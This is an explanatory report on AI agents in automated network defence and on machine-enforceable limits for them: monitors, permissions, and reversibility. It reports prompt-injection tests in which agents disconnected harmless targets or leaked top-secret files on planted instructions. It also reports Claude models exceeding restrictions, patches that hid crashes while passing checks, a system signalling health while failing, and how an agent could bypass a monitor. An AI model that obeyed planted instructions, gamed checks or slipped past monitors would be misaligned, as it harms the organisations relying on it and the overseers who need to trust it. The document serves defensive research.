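| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

All four models correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they also contained harmless targets, often without first looking up trusted evidence about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer mistakes than GPT-5.2, mainly because it seldom acted. It made at least one wrong containment in 72% of the episodes where it contained anything, compared with 70% for DeepSeek and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Barnes considers Sonnet better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer and made fewer mistakes overall.

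These percentages count episodes with any mistake, so they make the individual actions look worse than they were. The models made roughly three wrong containments for every seven correct ones. Under the break-even rule, isolating the server in the example above required only a 3.8% chance of being right, so 70% is ample. However, every episode contained a real attack. On a working network, nearly all suspicious events are harmless, so a much larger share of containments would be wrong if a model acted this readily.

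The models may also have acted more often because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it. All four models now have stronger successors, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Barnes also hid instructions to the models in some of the emails and logs, as an attacker might. Crude instructions rarely worked, but the models followed instructions tailored to the incident 15–25% of the time. An attacker who can't break into a payroll server might therefore get the defensive software to disconnect it.

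### A defence that costs more than the attack

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of false alarms so far. The test used a more realistic network, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, which is a closed network for security exercises. It had 37 virtual machines running real operating systems, with simulated employees who exchanged emails and opened files. An automated attacker had two hours to get further into the network.

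The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Nyberg and colleagues penalised them for every machine the attacker controlled and for every machine the defence put out of use. They compared a fixed rule, which acted on every alert, with two agents trained by reinforcement learning, one on data that included false alerts. Five people with experience of reading logs did the same task. The table gives the average total penalties with simulated employees present. Lower is better.

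| Defender | Attacker takes the fastest route | Attacker explores widely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker that took the fastest route, doing nothing led to less total damage than using any of the automated defenders. The best of them reduced the damage from the intrusion from 2,883 to 1,655, but caused another 4,157 by shutting down and disconnecting machines. Human defenders only matched the result of doing nothing. Against the attacker that explored widely, which captured more valuable machines, the same automated defender did better than doing nothing, though human defenders still did far better.

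Most of the excess cost came from false alerts that ordinary employees set off. For the best agent to beat doing nothing, intrusions by the fast attacker would have had to be about 25% more costly without simulated employees and about 3.4 times as costly with them. Training an agent with false alerts helped a good deal, because the agent learned to wait 94% of the time rather than 85%.

Only two or three people faced each attacker, so their lead is less certain than it looks in the table. The penalties also depend on how much an organisation values keeping machines running, and these organisers valued it highly. The defenders had no command to restart or reconnect a machine, so they were penalised for each mistake until the two hours ended. Commercial products that can undo an action would do better.

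### From the simulator to a warship

A trained agent usually performs worse when it is moved from a simulator to a real network. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which agents succeeded as little as 66% of the time after moving to an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines. A live network differs even more from a simulator because it has real attackers and employees.

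*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) explains two ways this happens. An agent may learn to exploit a quirk of the simulator that no real network shares. If the simulator has no ordinary users, the agent may also learn to stop attacks in ways that would prevent everyone from working. Lohn and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every computer, which it could achieve by switching them all off.

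Lohn and colleagues wrote for two research centres, one at the Alan Turing Institute in London and one at Georgetown University in Washington. In June 2023 they found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. After interviewing 23 experts, they set out six requirements for a trustworthy one:

- It adapts to new threats.
- It keeps logs that people can audit.
- People can redirect or stop it.
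- It gives people enough information to follow what is happening.
- Attackers cannot steal or tamper with it.
- It works on networks that differ from the one it trained on.

They also wanted policymakers to set thresholds of capability and trustworthiness that an agent must reach before it may make decisions at a given level of risk. The break-even rule gives the accuracy that each action needs, so it could supply part of such a threshold. But the Swedish results suggest that an agent's accuracy in a simulator is a poor estimate of its accuracy on a live network.

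The UK tried to close this gap with Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a four-year military research programme that ended in March 2025. It aimed for what its organisers called "Full Auto" defence of military vehicles, ships and other systems. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, published by the lead contractor, Frazer-Nash, reports research spending of more than £20 million across over 100 tasks.

One team put a group of trained agents onto a close replica of the system that runs the machinery on Royal Navy ships, which the contractor believes was a world first. Another installed a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone. Early field trials showed that the agent could carry out its responses there, but this does not establish that it would choose the right one during an attack. Both accounts are the contractor's descriptions of its own programme. In a less successful project, the software could scan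 remote machines for weaknesses but missed several that the team had planted, and it did not finish the repairs in the time available.

Automated defenders trained by reinforcement learning are not yet in ordinary use. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues still knew of none that was choosing responses on a production network.

### Repairing software without people

AI has done better at finding and repairing flaws in software, where it can test its work before anyone uses the result. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching widely used open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted.

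The competing AI systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, at about $152 per task. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, while Zhang, Park and colleagues counted 25 in *SoK* (2026), a later study of the competition.

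Zhang and colleagues found that reliability mattered more to the result than skill at finding flaws. Three of the seven systems had severe stability problems. Two probably failed because one large program filled their disks, and another system ran out of memory. The winning system failed on every task involving one particular program, yet kept sending the routine signals that showed it was running. A supervisor who relied on those signals would have thought the system was working properly.

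Patch accuracy was 84% for the winner and 79% for the runner-up, but 32% and 23% for the third- and fourth-placed teams, mostly because those two submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks. The rules hardly discouraged this. A team that was wrong half the time on a task lost only 6% of its points there, but an organisation that installed those patches automatically could lose much more.

Automatic tests also missed some bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two AI programming agents, using models from around the time of the competition. Human experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some hid the crash without repairing its cause. One made an image program produce the wrong colours along edges, and another introduced a memory leak. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but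 a patch can usually wait for human review, so there is little reason to skip that review.

### Automatic containment in commercial use

Trained agents remain in laboratories, but companies already let simpler software contain attacks without human approval. Many security teams have playbooks that isolate or rebuild a computer as soon as a known sign of attack appears.

Microsoft's Defender security products include a more elaborate version called automatic attack disruption. When the system classifies activity as an ongoing attack, it can disable a compromised user's account or "contain" a suspicious device, which Microsoft describes as blocking communication to and from it. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that it can also block the IP addresses of devices that the organisation does not manage. Microsoft has been extending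 these actions to other companies' services, including the login provider Okta and Amazon's cloud.

Staff can reverse the actions that Microsoft's automatic attack disruption takes. According to Microsoft, they open a page that lists every automatic and manual response, select the action and choose "Undo". Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* tells customers to release devices and accounts after investigating the incident and dealing with the threat.

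Administrators can also exclude particular user accounts and IP addresses from automatic action. Microsoft advises against this because it makes the system less effective. This advice is reasonable for most accounts, since an intruder who steals an excluded account can keep using it until a person intervenes. But a hospital may sensibly accept that risk for the accounts of doctors on duty. A higher threshold for those accounts would fit the break-even rule better than excluding them, which amounts to a threshold of 100%.

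To set any of these thresholds well, a customer needs to know how often the system mistakenly contains something harmless. Vendors rarely publish this rate. The figures they advertise, such as ReliaQuest's four-minute containment time, usually measure speed. Microsoft says it monitors its signals and investigates threats to keep its protection accurate, but an error rate would be more useful. Microsoft could estimate one from the actions customers undo, but it would have to ask why they undid them, because staff also release a device after removing a real intruder.

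### When security software does the damage

After an update in April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for a virus and quarantined it. Affected computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. A group of hospitals in Rhode Island postponed some elective operations and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

The quarantine was reversible in principle, since the file was harmless and technicians could put it back. But they could not send the correction to computers that had lost their connection, so they had to visit many of them in person.

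The largest failure of security software began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent customers an automatic update to help its software detect new attack techniques. The update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. Because the software runs at the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

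This outage was a failure of automatic updating. No AI had mistaken a harmless computer for an infected one, and a bad update could have caused the same outage in software that asked permission before every containment. People often cite the outage as a warning about autonomous defence, but it is poor evidence of how often AI would choose the wrong action.

CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how far one mistake can spread. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing at startup before they could download the fix. An error in software that thousands of organisations share can reach them all within minutes, while an analyst who wrongly isolates a server harms only one. The *C* in the break-even rule usually covers a single mistaken action, so an organisation that uses the rule also needs to allow for the rare error that disables everything at once.

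## Writing limits that a machine can apply

A rule that software can check has to refer to facts that the software can look up. If a hospital instructs its defensive software to protect the network and do no harm, the software can't check an action against that instruction. Suspending an account at two in the morning might stop a theft of patient records but leave a ward without its drug charts, and the instruction doesn't specify which matters more. The software could check a rule such as "do not suspend the account of anyone on tonight's rota".

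Published tests of AI agents rarely contain rules that specific. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 sets of tests for agents' safety and security. In 61% of them, the designers gave the agent no safety rules and expected it to rely on common sense. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining what was unsafe.

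The researchers then took detailed policies for three kinds of agent and worked out which requirements ordinary program code could enforce. Code could enforce 42 of 51 for customer service and 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant, but only 34 of 57 for managing medical records. Language models drafted the medical policy, so a real hospital's policy might give a different result. Nearly all the enforceable requirements needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. When the agents had these requirements only as written instructions, they broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing the requirements in code stopped those violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

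Code could not enforce requirements that depend on judgement. One policy told the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked, and a program can't reliably tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back". Security teams face the same compromise. "Do not disrupt patient care" might become "do not isolate any computer on this list", which works only while the list is correct.

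### What a limit can restrict

A limit on defensive software can restrict at least eight things, and each depends on different information.

| What the rule restricts | Example for a hospital | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Isolate computers and suspend accounts, but never delete files | What each command really does |
| Assets | Office laptops only | Which computers exist and what they are for |
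| Times | Not during approved maintenance | The current change calendar |
| Data sensitivity | Not on systems that hold patient records | How staff have labelled the data |
| Duration | One hour at most | When the action began |
| Number of systems | At most 20 laptops at once | What other defensive software has already isolated |
| Reversibility | Only actions that staff can undo | Whether the undo still works |
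| Confidence | Only if an attack is at least 80% likely | How often the software is right when it reports 80% |

Designers of defensive agents mostly restrict which actions the agents can take. Shahriar and colleagues found that even agents with permission to act usually keep to lower-risk work, such as handling alerts or running predefined repairs. A list of permitted actions is a weak limit by itself, because the same command may isolate a hospital receptionist's laptop or the login server. Adding restrictions tightens the limit, but the hospital then has more records to keep up to date.

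Some restrictions also fail when several agents follow them separately. Two agents that each obey a cap of 20 laptops can together isolate 40 unless they share a count. A confidence threshold fails if the agent is overconfident. An agent that reports 80% confidence when it is right only half the time will pass the check too often, so the hospital needs to compare its past estimates with what investigators later found.

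### Which actions staff can undo

Many proposals for automated defence allow reversible actions and restrict the rest, so they need a clear definition of "reversible". Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever took the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

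McAfee's mistaken quarantine in 2010 failed the second condition, because many computers needed a visit from a technician. Suspending a doctor's account can fail the third, because restoring the account doesn't undo a treatment she gave without access to the drug chart.

Waghmare and Sufi grade agents' actions from R0 (only reading data) to R4 (which includes sending information to outsiders). An R1 action can be undone exactly, while undoing an R2 action leaves a small difference that the responsible person has agreed to accept. Any action the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

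An undo can also destroy other people's work. In the researchers' file tests, restoring a saved copy erased changes others had made after the agent's edit. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row added later, even though the database then matched its original state. A security agent that restored a server from last night's copy would erase today's orders. Before restoring the copy, the agent should check whether anything has changed since it acted.

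People may also disagree about what is reversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings, agreed with 75 and thought 67 should be higher, meaning the actions were harder to undo. He is one of the project's two researchers and mostly approved suggestions from an AI in batches, so this is not an independent measure of accuracy. But his review suggests that "reversible actions only" is too vague to be a limit until somebody has classified each action.

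### An operational design domain for cyber defence

Designers of self-driving cars face a similar problem because they can't list every situation a car will meet. Instead, they define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself. A driverless taxi's domain might cover certain streets in dry weather below a certain speed. Outside those conditions, the car has to hand control to a person or stop safely.

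Kang and colleagues adapted this idea to cyber defence in October 2026. They define a security operational design domain as

ODD<sub>sec</sub> ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

where *A* is the kinds of asset, *T* the periods of time, *D* the levels of data sensitivity and *P* the possible defensive responses. The product on the right contains every combination of the four, and the domain is the selection of combinations that the organisation authorises. For example, five kinds of asset, three periods, three levels of sensitivity and six responses make 270 combinations, of which a company might authorise thirty. Because it authorises combinations, it can let the agent isolate a test server at any hour but only throttle the payroll server.

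Their sample domain for a company is simpler than the definition allows, because it lists the values for each dimension separately:

| Dimension | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside live services, test accounts | Administrative roles on live systems, customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
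| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one computer | Revoke every credential in the organisation, change policies that affect other customers |

The right-hand column gives a different consequence in each row. The agent needs two people's approval to act on a restricted asset, and explicit permission before it touches sensitive data. If it lacks up-to-date information about planned changes, it can only propose containment. It may not use the restricted responses at all.

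The times in this sample could leave a company unprotected when it most needs automation. "Supervised normal operation" does not cover nights when the only analyst is asleep, so a company that wants the agent to act then has to approve those hours as a quiet period.

Kang and colleagues also include a context condition, Φ(ω, *c*), which can widen the domain in an emergency. Here ω is a combination and *c* is what the system can observe about the situation, such as the incident's severity. In their example, the agent may temporarily isolate a live server, which the ordinary domain forbids, if it has strong evidence of ransomware and a fresh attestation (a recent signed statement that software is in its expected state). The example is a better guide to what they mean than their formula, which applies Φ only to combinations already inside the domain and so cannot widen it.

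The framework also puts the agent in one of four control states:

- **Advisory:** the agent proposes an action and a person approves it.
- **Reversible automatic:** the agent acts alone if it can undo the action within a set time, such as quarantining a computer for a few minutes.
- **High-impact automatic:** the agent takes a serious action that people authorised in advance, and people must review it afterwards.
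- **Halt:** the agent stops, and its access shrinks to a minimum.

Events such as an alarm, a human override or a failed check on a software update move the agent between states. The advisory state keeps a human in the loop. In the two automatic states, the human is on or off the loop depending on whether anyone could step in, which the framework measures by intervention probability.

### The migration that looked like ransomware

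Kang and colleagues test the framework on a hypothetical mistake. An agent notices bulk file renaming on an important application server, as often happens when ransomware encrypts files. The agent isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes its service principal, the identity that a program uses to log in. But an approved migration is renaming the files, and isolating the server takes down a service customers are using.

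The company's limits did not mention the migration. A rule like this would have prevented the outage:

*Before isolating a server, check the change calendar. If it lists an approved change on that server now, or if it is out of date, propose the isolation and wait for a person.*

To apply the rule, the agent needs to know which servers the migration affects, when it starts and finishes, and when somebody last updated the calendar. If the IT department arranged the migration by email, the agent can't find any of this. Kang and colleagues hold the company responsible for failing to connect the agent to its change records. They also recommend requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending automatic containment after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical system.

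Checking for two signs of ransomware would help only if a migration didn't produce both. For example, bulk renaming and the deletion of old backups might together suggest ransomware, but a migration could involve both.

Under the sample domain, isolating a customer-facing server would already have required two people's approval. But the emergency condition could have removed that requirement, because bulk renaming might count as strong evidence of ransomware. The emergency condition therefore needs the calendar check too, or it could allow a mistake that the ordinary limits would have stopped.

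The calendar rule also helps an intruder who can read the calendar, because they can start encrypting during the migration, when the agent will only propose a response. The company could reduce this risk by exempting only file renames made by the migration account on the listed servers. The agent could then respond at once to anything else, and the intruder would also have to steal that account to exploit the exemption.

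It is also easy to put an action in the wrong control state. Kang and colleagues classify the whole response as "reversible automatic", but freezing a service principal on a critical system is a high-impact action by their own definition. A busy security team will probably make similar mistakes, since even the people who designed the states misplaced an action.

In their other example, maintenance makes the company's clocks drift. One-time login codes depend on accurate clocks, so many legitimate logins fail at once. The agent mistakes this for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes every credential in the organisation. Its limits did not cap how many accounts it could affect. Kang and colleagues would require both a security supervisor and the manager responsible for accounts to approve before the agent could revoke credentials on that scale. They would let it use milder measures, such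 as slowing down login attempts or asking for more proof of identity.

Both examples are thought experiments in which Kang and colleagues applied their criteria to assumptions they had written themselves, without measuring a working security operations centre. The examples show that the framework can be used to find the missing rule after an outage. Only a field test could show whether a team would have thought of the rule beforehand.

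### Commands, playbooks and permissions

Software can apply a rule only if someone has written it in a form the software can read. Several existing formats cover parts of this job, including OpenC2 and CACAO, from the industry standards body OASIS, and Cedar, an access-policy language from Amazon.

| Format | What it describes | What it leaves to people or other software |
|---|---|---|
| OpenC2 | One command to a security device | Whether the command is justified |
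| CACAO | A sequence of steps for handling an incident | Whether an agent may run the steps without approval |
| Cedar | Who may do what, to which systems, under what conditions | How to carry out the action |

An OpenC2 command needs only an action and a target. This one isolates a laptop for an hour, which OpenC2 expresses as 3.6 million milliseconds:

```
{
  "action": "contain",
  "target": { "device": { "hostname": "office-laptop-14" } },
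  "args": { "duration": 3600000 }
}
```

If the sender of an OpenC2 command leaves out the timing, the command takes effect immediately and never expires. In version 1.0, published in 2019, OASIS assumed that somebody had already detected the event and properly decided to act. The draft of version 2.0 still leaves the choice of response to other systems. OpenC2 is therefore useful for carrying out a decision within limits, but it can't express most of those limits.

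OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (2023) lets a team write whole playbooks, with steps that run in order, in parallel or only under certain conditions, including steps for a person to do by hand. A playbook can have a start date and an expiry date, and its creator can revoke it. According to *Cybersecurity Playbook Sharing with STIX 2.1* (2022), teams can also sign playbooks digitally and include OpenC2 commands in them. But many playbooks are still ordinary documents and spreadsheets, which *From Legacy to Standard* (2025) describes as laborious to share or run automatically.

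Each playbook can also carry an impact score from 0 to 100 that rates how much running it might affect the organisation. A company might let its agent run any playbook that scores below 20. But the playbook's producer sets the score subjectively, and OASIS defines 0 as either harmless or undefined. The rule would therefore let the agent run a playbook whose impact nobody had assessed.

Permissions are closer to what most people mean by limits. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a particular user or program on a particular resource, with optional "when" and "unless" conditions. A hospital could write one of its limits like this:

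```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"night-defender",
  action == Action::"isolate",
  resource in Group::"office-laptops"
)
when {
  context.confidence >= 80 &&
  context.minutesRequested <= 60 &&
  context.laptopsIsolated < 20 &&
  context.calendarAgeMinutes <= 15
}
unless { context.approvedChange };
```

The agent may isolate an office laptop for up to an hour if it is at least 80% confident of an attack, fewer than 20 laptops are already isolated and the change calendar is at most 15 minutes old. It may not do so if the calendar lists an approved change on that laptop.

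Cedar relies on other software to supply every value in the conditions. If the agent reports its own confidence, for example, an overconfident agent will pass the check. If a value is missing, Cedar can't evaluate the rule and ignores it. Here that blocks the isolation, because Cedar denies any action that no rule permits. But if the hospital had written the calendar check as a separate "forbid" rule, a missing value would make Cedar ignore that rule, and another rule might then permit the isolation.

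Cedar also keeps no record of earlier actions, so other software has to count the isolated laptops. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a policy language that can count an agent's calls directly. *Sapien* (2026) describes one that also checks each call against the sequence of calls before it. A team could use such a language to make an agent look up who uses a laptop before isolating it. Such a rule would have forced the models in Barnes's tests to look up evidence before acting, though not to interpret it correctly.

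### Rules that an AI writes

Translating written policies into hundreds of these rules by hand takes a long time, but AI can now do much of it. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to turn policies into Cedar rules. A conventional program checked the rules for errors and contradictions, a second model judged whether they matched the original meaning, and the first model revised them.

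Mondl and colleagues tried the automatic method on the 88-rule medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study. Hong's team had written code for 23 of the rules, and the automatic method covered many more. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of an AI agent doing ordinary medical-records tasks. The agent tried to write to a record in 259 of these runs, and the new rules blocked 253 of them.

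Some of those attempts broke sensible rules, but a block rate of 98% on ordinary work suggests that the policy was far too strict to use as it stood. Two of the rules that most often blocked actions required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before writing. A confirmation rule is reasonable when a doctor is at the screen, but it forbids the action entirely when nobody is there to answer. A team that automatically converts an ordinary security policy into code could unintentionally forbid containment at night in the same way.

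Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered, but not whether the agent could still do its job. They acknowledge that overly strict rules can lead developers to switch off the protection entirely.

### Facts, priorities and exceptions

Some limits are hard to write in any language. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a rule can test only what the system can observe. If nobody has registered the clerk's transfer of patient records, it will look like theft no matter how precise the hospital's rule is.

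Zhou and Zhang warn that when an operation is delayed, the conditions under which somebody approved it may no longer hold. Suppose an analyst authorises the agent to isolate a server if the attack spreads. The attack spreads two hours later, but by then the server has taken over the drug charts from another server that failed. The agent should check what the server does when the analyst gives permission, and again immediately before isolating it.

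Conflicting goals are a different problem, because better information doesn't resolve them. Hong and colleagues originally planned to write explicit rules for 20 existing sets of tests that lacked them, but found that the tests often contradicted one another. One test required the agent to refuse a question about a potential customer on privacy grounds, while another required it to answer an almost identical question, so no rule could have satisfied both. A hospital's managers may have equally inconsistent expectations about protecting records and keeping wards running, and may discover this only when the security team asks them to approve a rule.

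Somebody then has to choose. The hospital might allow its software to block bulk downloads but never to suspend an on-duty doctor's account, even if a thief could then read a few more records. The security team shouldn't decide this alone, since it isn't responsible for the patients. In triage, the conflict is between casualties, and even precise wording leaves a value judgement to make.

Rules for an agent need a default for situations they don't cover. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that fixed monitoring rules work poorly as workloads and attacks change. Refusing any action the rules don't mention protects the network from the agent, but it also lets a new kind of attack continue. An organisation can set different defaults for different assets. It might let the agent isolate an office laptop after any severe alert, even one of an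 unfamiliar type, but only let it propose action on a server that supports patient care.

Emergency exceptions are the most dangerous part of a policy, because an attacker can try to trigger them. If the agent may isolate live servers when it sees strong signs of ransomware, an intruder who lacks the access to take down the payroll server may only need to create and rename a few thousand files on it. An attacker could also exploit an exception that restrains the agent. If the policy suspends automatic containment during migrations, and any employee can add a migration to the change calendar, an attacker with one stolen password can turn off containment before he attacks.

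Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source with the authority to permit one. An email announcing a migration could make the agent look more closely at the calendar, but only a calendar entry that an authorised manager has approved should change the agent's limits. The hospital would then have to protect the calendar about as carefully as it protects the agent.

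### Keeping limits narrow and current

The usual way to contain the damage from an imperfect rule is to grant less authority for less time. The agent could receive a grant for each incident, covering only the computers that show signs of the attack, instead of standing permission to isolate any laptop. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes similar systems. One turns a trusted request into a short-lived certificate that covers only the tools the task needs. Another, Progent, automatically accepts changes that narrow an agent's permissions but requires separate approval for changes that widen them. It uses a program called a solver to tell the two apart.

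This conflicts with an emergency condition that widens the limits when nobody is available to approve. The best compromise is probably for people to approve the extension in advance and keep it small. For example, they might let the agent isolate one live server for 15 minutes. An attacker who faked the evidence once would cause a 15-minute outage, but one who could fake it every 15 minutes would keep the server offline. The extension therefore also needs a limit on how often the agent can use it.

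Expiry times can be harmful if a team chooses them carelessly. Suppose an agent is allowed to isolate a laptop for one hour, and it isolates an infected one at three in the morning. The laptop rejoins the network at four and can spread the infection until the analyst arrives at eight. For an ordinary office laptop, it would be safer to keep it isolated until somebody has examined it. A doctor's laptop may need the short limit, because isolating it by mistake does more harm.

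The agent's authority can also expire at a bad time. The sample playbook in OASIS's CACAO standard stops being valid at the end of 31 December, when few offices have staff in to renew it. A system with expiry dates should warn people well before each one, and should not let all of an agent's defensive powers lapse on the same night.

Rehearsal can reveal mistakes in the rules before an attack does. Kang and colleagues want a team to practise undoing every reversible action and to time the recovery. If recovery fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act automatically until the team has fixed the problem and repeated the test. A team can also replay old logs through its rules, as Mondl and colleagues did. A year of logs would probably include several migrations, and the team could see whether the agent would have isolated the servers involved. Replay works less well for rare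 attacks, and it can't show how people or attackers would have reacted to the agent's actions.

The team also has to review its rules when the network changes. An annual review would not have helped the hospital that moved its drug charts to another server, because the old rule was wrong from the day of the move. It would be better to make updating the rule part of the move, so that the IT department can't finish until somebody has confirmed which servers the software must leave alone.

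## Enforcing limits while the system is running

Even an accurate, up-to-date rule restrains an AI agent only if something enforces it. Putting the rule in the agent's instructions is the simplest method, but it does not guarantee that the agent will follow the rule. A language model processes its instructions together with everything else it reads, which may include text planted by an attacker. A runtime monitor is a separate program between the agent and the systems the agent controls. It checks each proposed action against the rules and can block it, so an attacker who has misled the model still has to get past the monitor.

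Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested an agent with and without a monitor checking its actions. They asked the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained instructions to send top-secret files to an outside address, presented as part of a compulsory audit. Without the monitor, the agent leaked the files in all five trials, although its own instructions told it not to. With the monitor, it leaked nothing and still completed an ordinary version of the task every time.

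Five trials of a small model can't show how often this trick would work on a stronger one. But larger models have also exceeded their restrictions without being attacked. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had done so during evaluations and internal use.

An agent can also break a rule without anyone noticing. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested agents on simulated airline customer service, where the booking software carried out any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o-mini failed, the booking records ended up wrong without any error message. Similarly, if a security agent isolates a server it should have left alone, the firewall may report success.

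In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider explains that every relevant action must pass through the monitor and that the program being monitored must be unable to alter the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor covers an agent's tools and common software for web requests, but an agent could bypass it by opening a network connection directly. The monitor also needs accurate information, such as an up-to-date list of clinical servers.

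### Permission at the point of action

Burak Oktenli applies this idea to military systems in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. Pentagon policy requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but he argues that it provides no mechanism to ensure that they do. If a system acts before its supervisor can respond, the commander is responsible for a decision she did not make.

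Oktenli proposes three design rules:

- A mechanism outside the AI enforces permission at the point of action, preferably with the help of hardware that the AI does not control.
- Before a high-stakes action, the system holds for a limited time. If authorisation does not arrive, it aborts.
- The system's authority depends on what is at stake. It might gather more sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval.

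Every proposed action then has one of four outcomes: the system acts, hands the decision to a person, holds or aborts.

Oktenli considers an action unauthorised in practice if it finishes before anyone can intervene. Supporters of limits set in advance would reply that the commander authorised the action when she set the limits. Oktenli partly accepts this in his third rule, which lets the system take low-stakes actions without asking.

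The second rule suits missile strikes better than ransomware. Suppose an analyst has an even chance of answering an alert within ten minutes, as in the earlier example. If the software holds for two minutes before isolating a laptop, there is only about a 13% chance that she will answer before the hold ends, and LockBit will have had two of the six minutes it needs to encrypt the files. Isolating a laptop is low-stakes, so Oktenli's design could skip the hold. But disconnecting a login server is both high-stakes and urgent, and his design would abort the disconnection if nobody answered. He reports no tests of how often aborting would be the right choice.

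### One night-time isolation

Suppose ransomware starts encrypting files on a hospital's appointment server at three in the morning. The hospital lets its defensive agent isolate individual servers that don't support patient care, but the agent proposes disconnecting all twelve servers in that part of the network, including two that hold drug charts. Several mechanisms could correct this proposal or limit its effects.

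The hospital first restricts the agent's credentials. The agent doesn't have the firewall's administrator password, so it must send its request to a gateway, a separate program that holds the password and uses it only for approved actions. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor can add credentials to web requests in this way. If the agent tries to bypass the gateway, the firewall rejects the request.

The gateway's runtime monitor then checks the proposal. In the design in *ActGov* (2026), an action must be within the permission for the current task and must not break any security rule. A language model may extract facts for the check, such as where a piece of information came from, but the decision follows fixed rules. Here the monitor rejects the proposal because the agent is not allowed to disconnect the drug-chart servers.

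A simple monitor would only block the forbidden action, leaving the ransomware free to spread. A shield, as it is called in reinforcement learning research, replaces that action with a permitted one. It can remove forbidden options before the agent chooses or correct the choice afterwards. At the hospital, the shield isolates only the appointment server.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language for enforcing limits on a running system. Each rule specifies an event, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, make the model reconsider or carry out a prepared action. One rule for a self-driving car increases its following distance when another vehicle is less than ten metres ahead. Somebody has to choose the prepared actions, and a badly chosen one could do as much harm as the action it replaces.

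Next, the gateway applies a rate limit. The hospital allows three server isolations an hour, and this is the second. If a faulty sensor made every server look infected, the agent could isolate three before the gateway stopped it.

The gateway also limits how long the approval lasts. The agent has two minutes to isolate this one server before it has to ask again. The server stays isolated after the permission expires, until somebody examines it. Palumbo and colleagues applied a similar rule to agents that searched a drug-safety database, with each approval covering only one session. Without the monitor, the agents made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still answered every question correctly.

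In an emergency, the agent may need wider permissions than it started with. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) found that only 6% of the changes its system proposed to an agent's permissions widened them and so needed approval. An analyst on duty would be able to handle that many requests, but at night, when nobody is available to approve them, the agent might have to work without the extra permissions.

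Before changing the firewall, the gateway saves the current settings and checks that staff have recently rehearsed restoring them, as Kang and colleagues recommend. For high-impact actions, Kang and colleagues also require a documented fallback with the lowest possible risk. The gateway then isolates the server and checks that other machines can no longer reach it.

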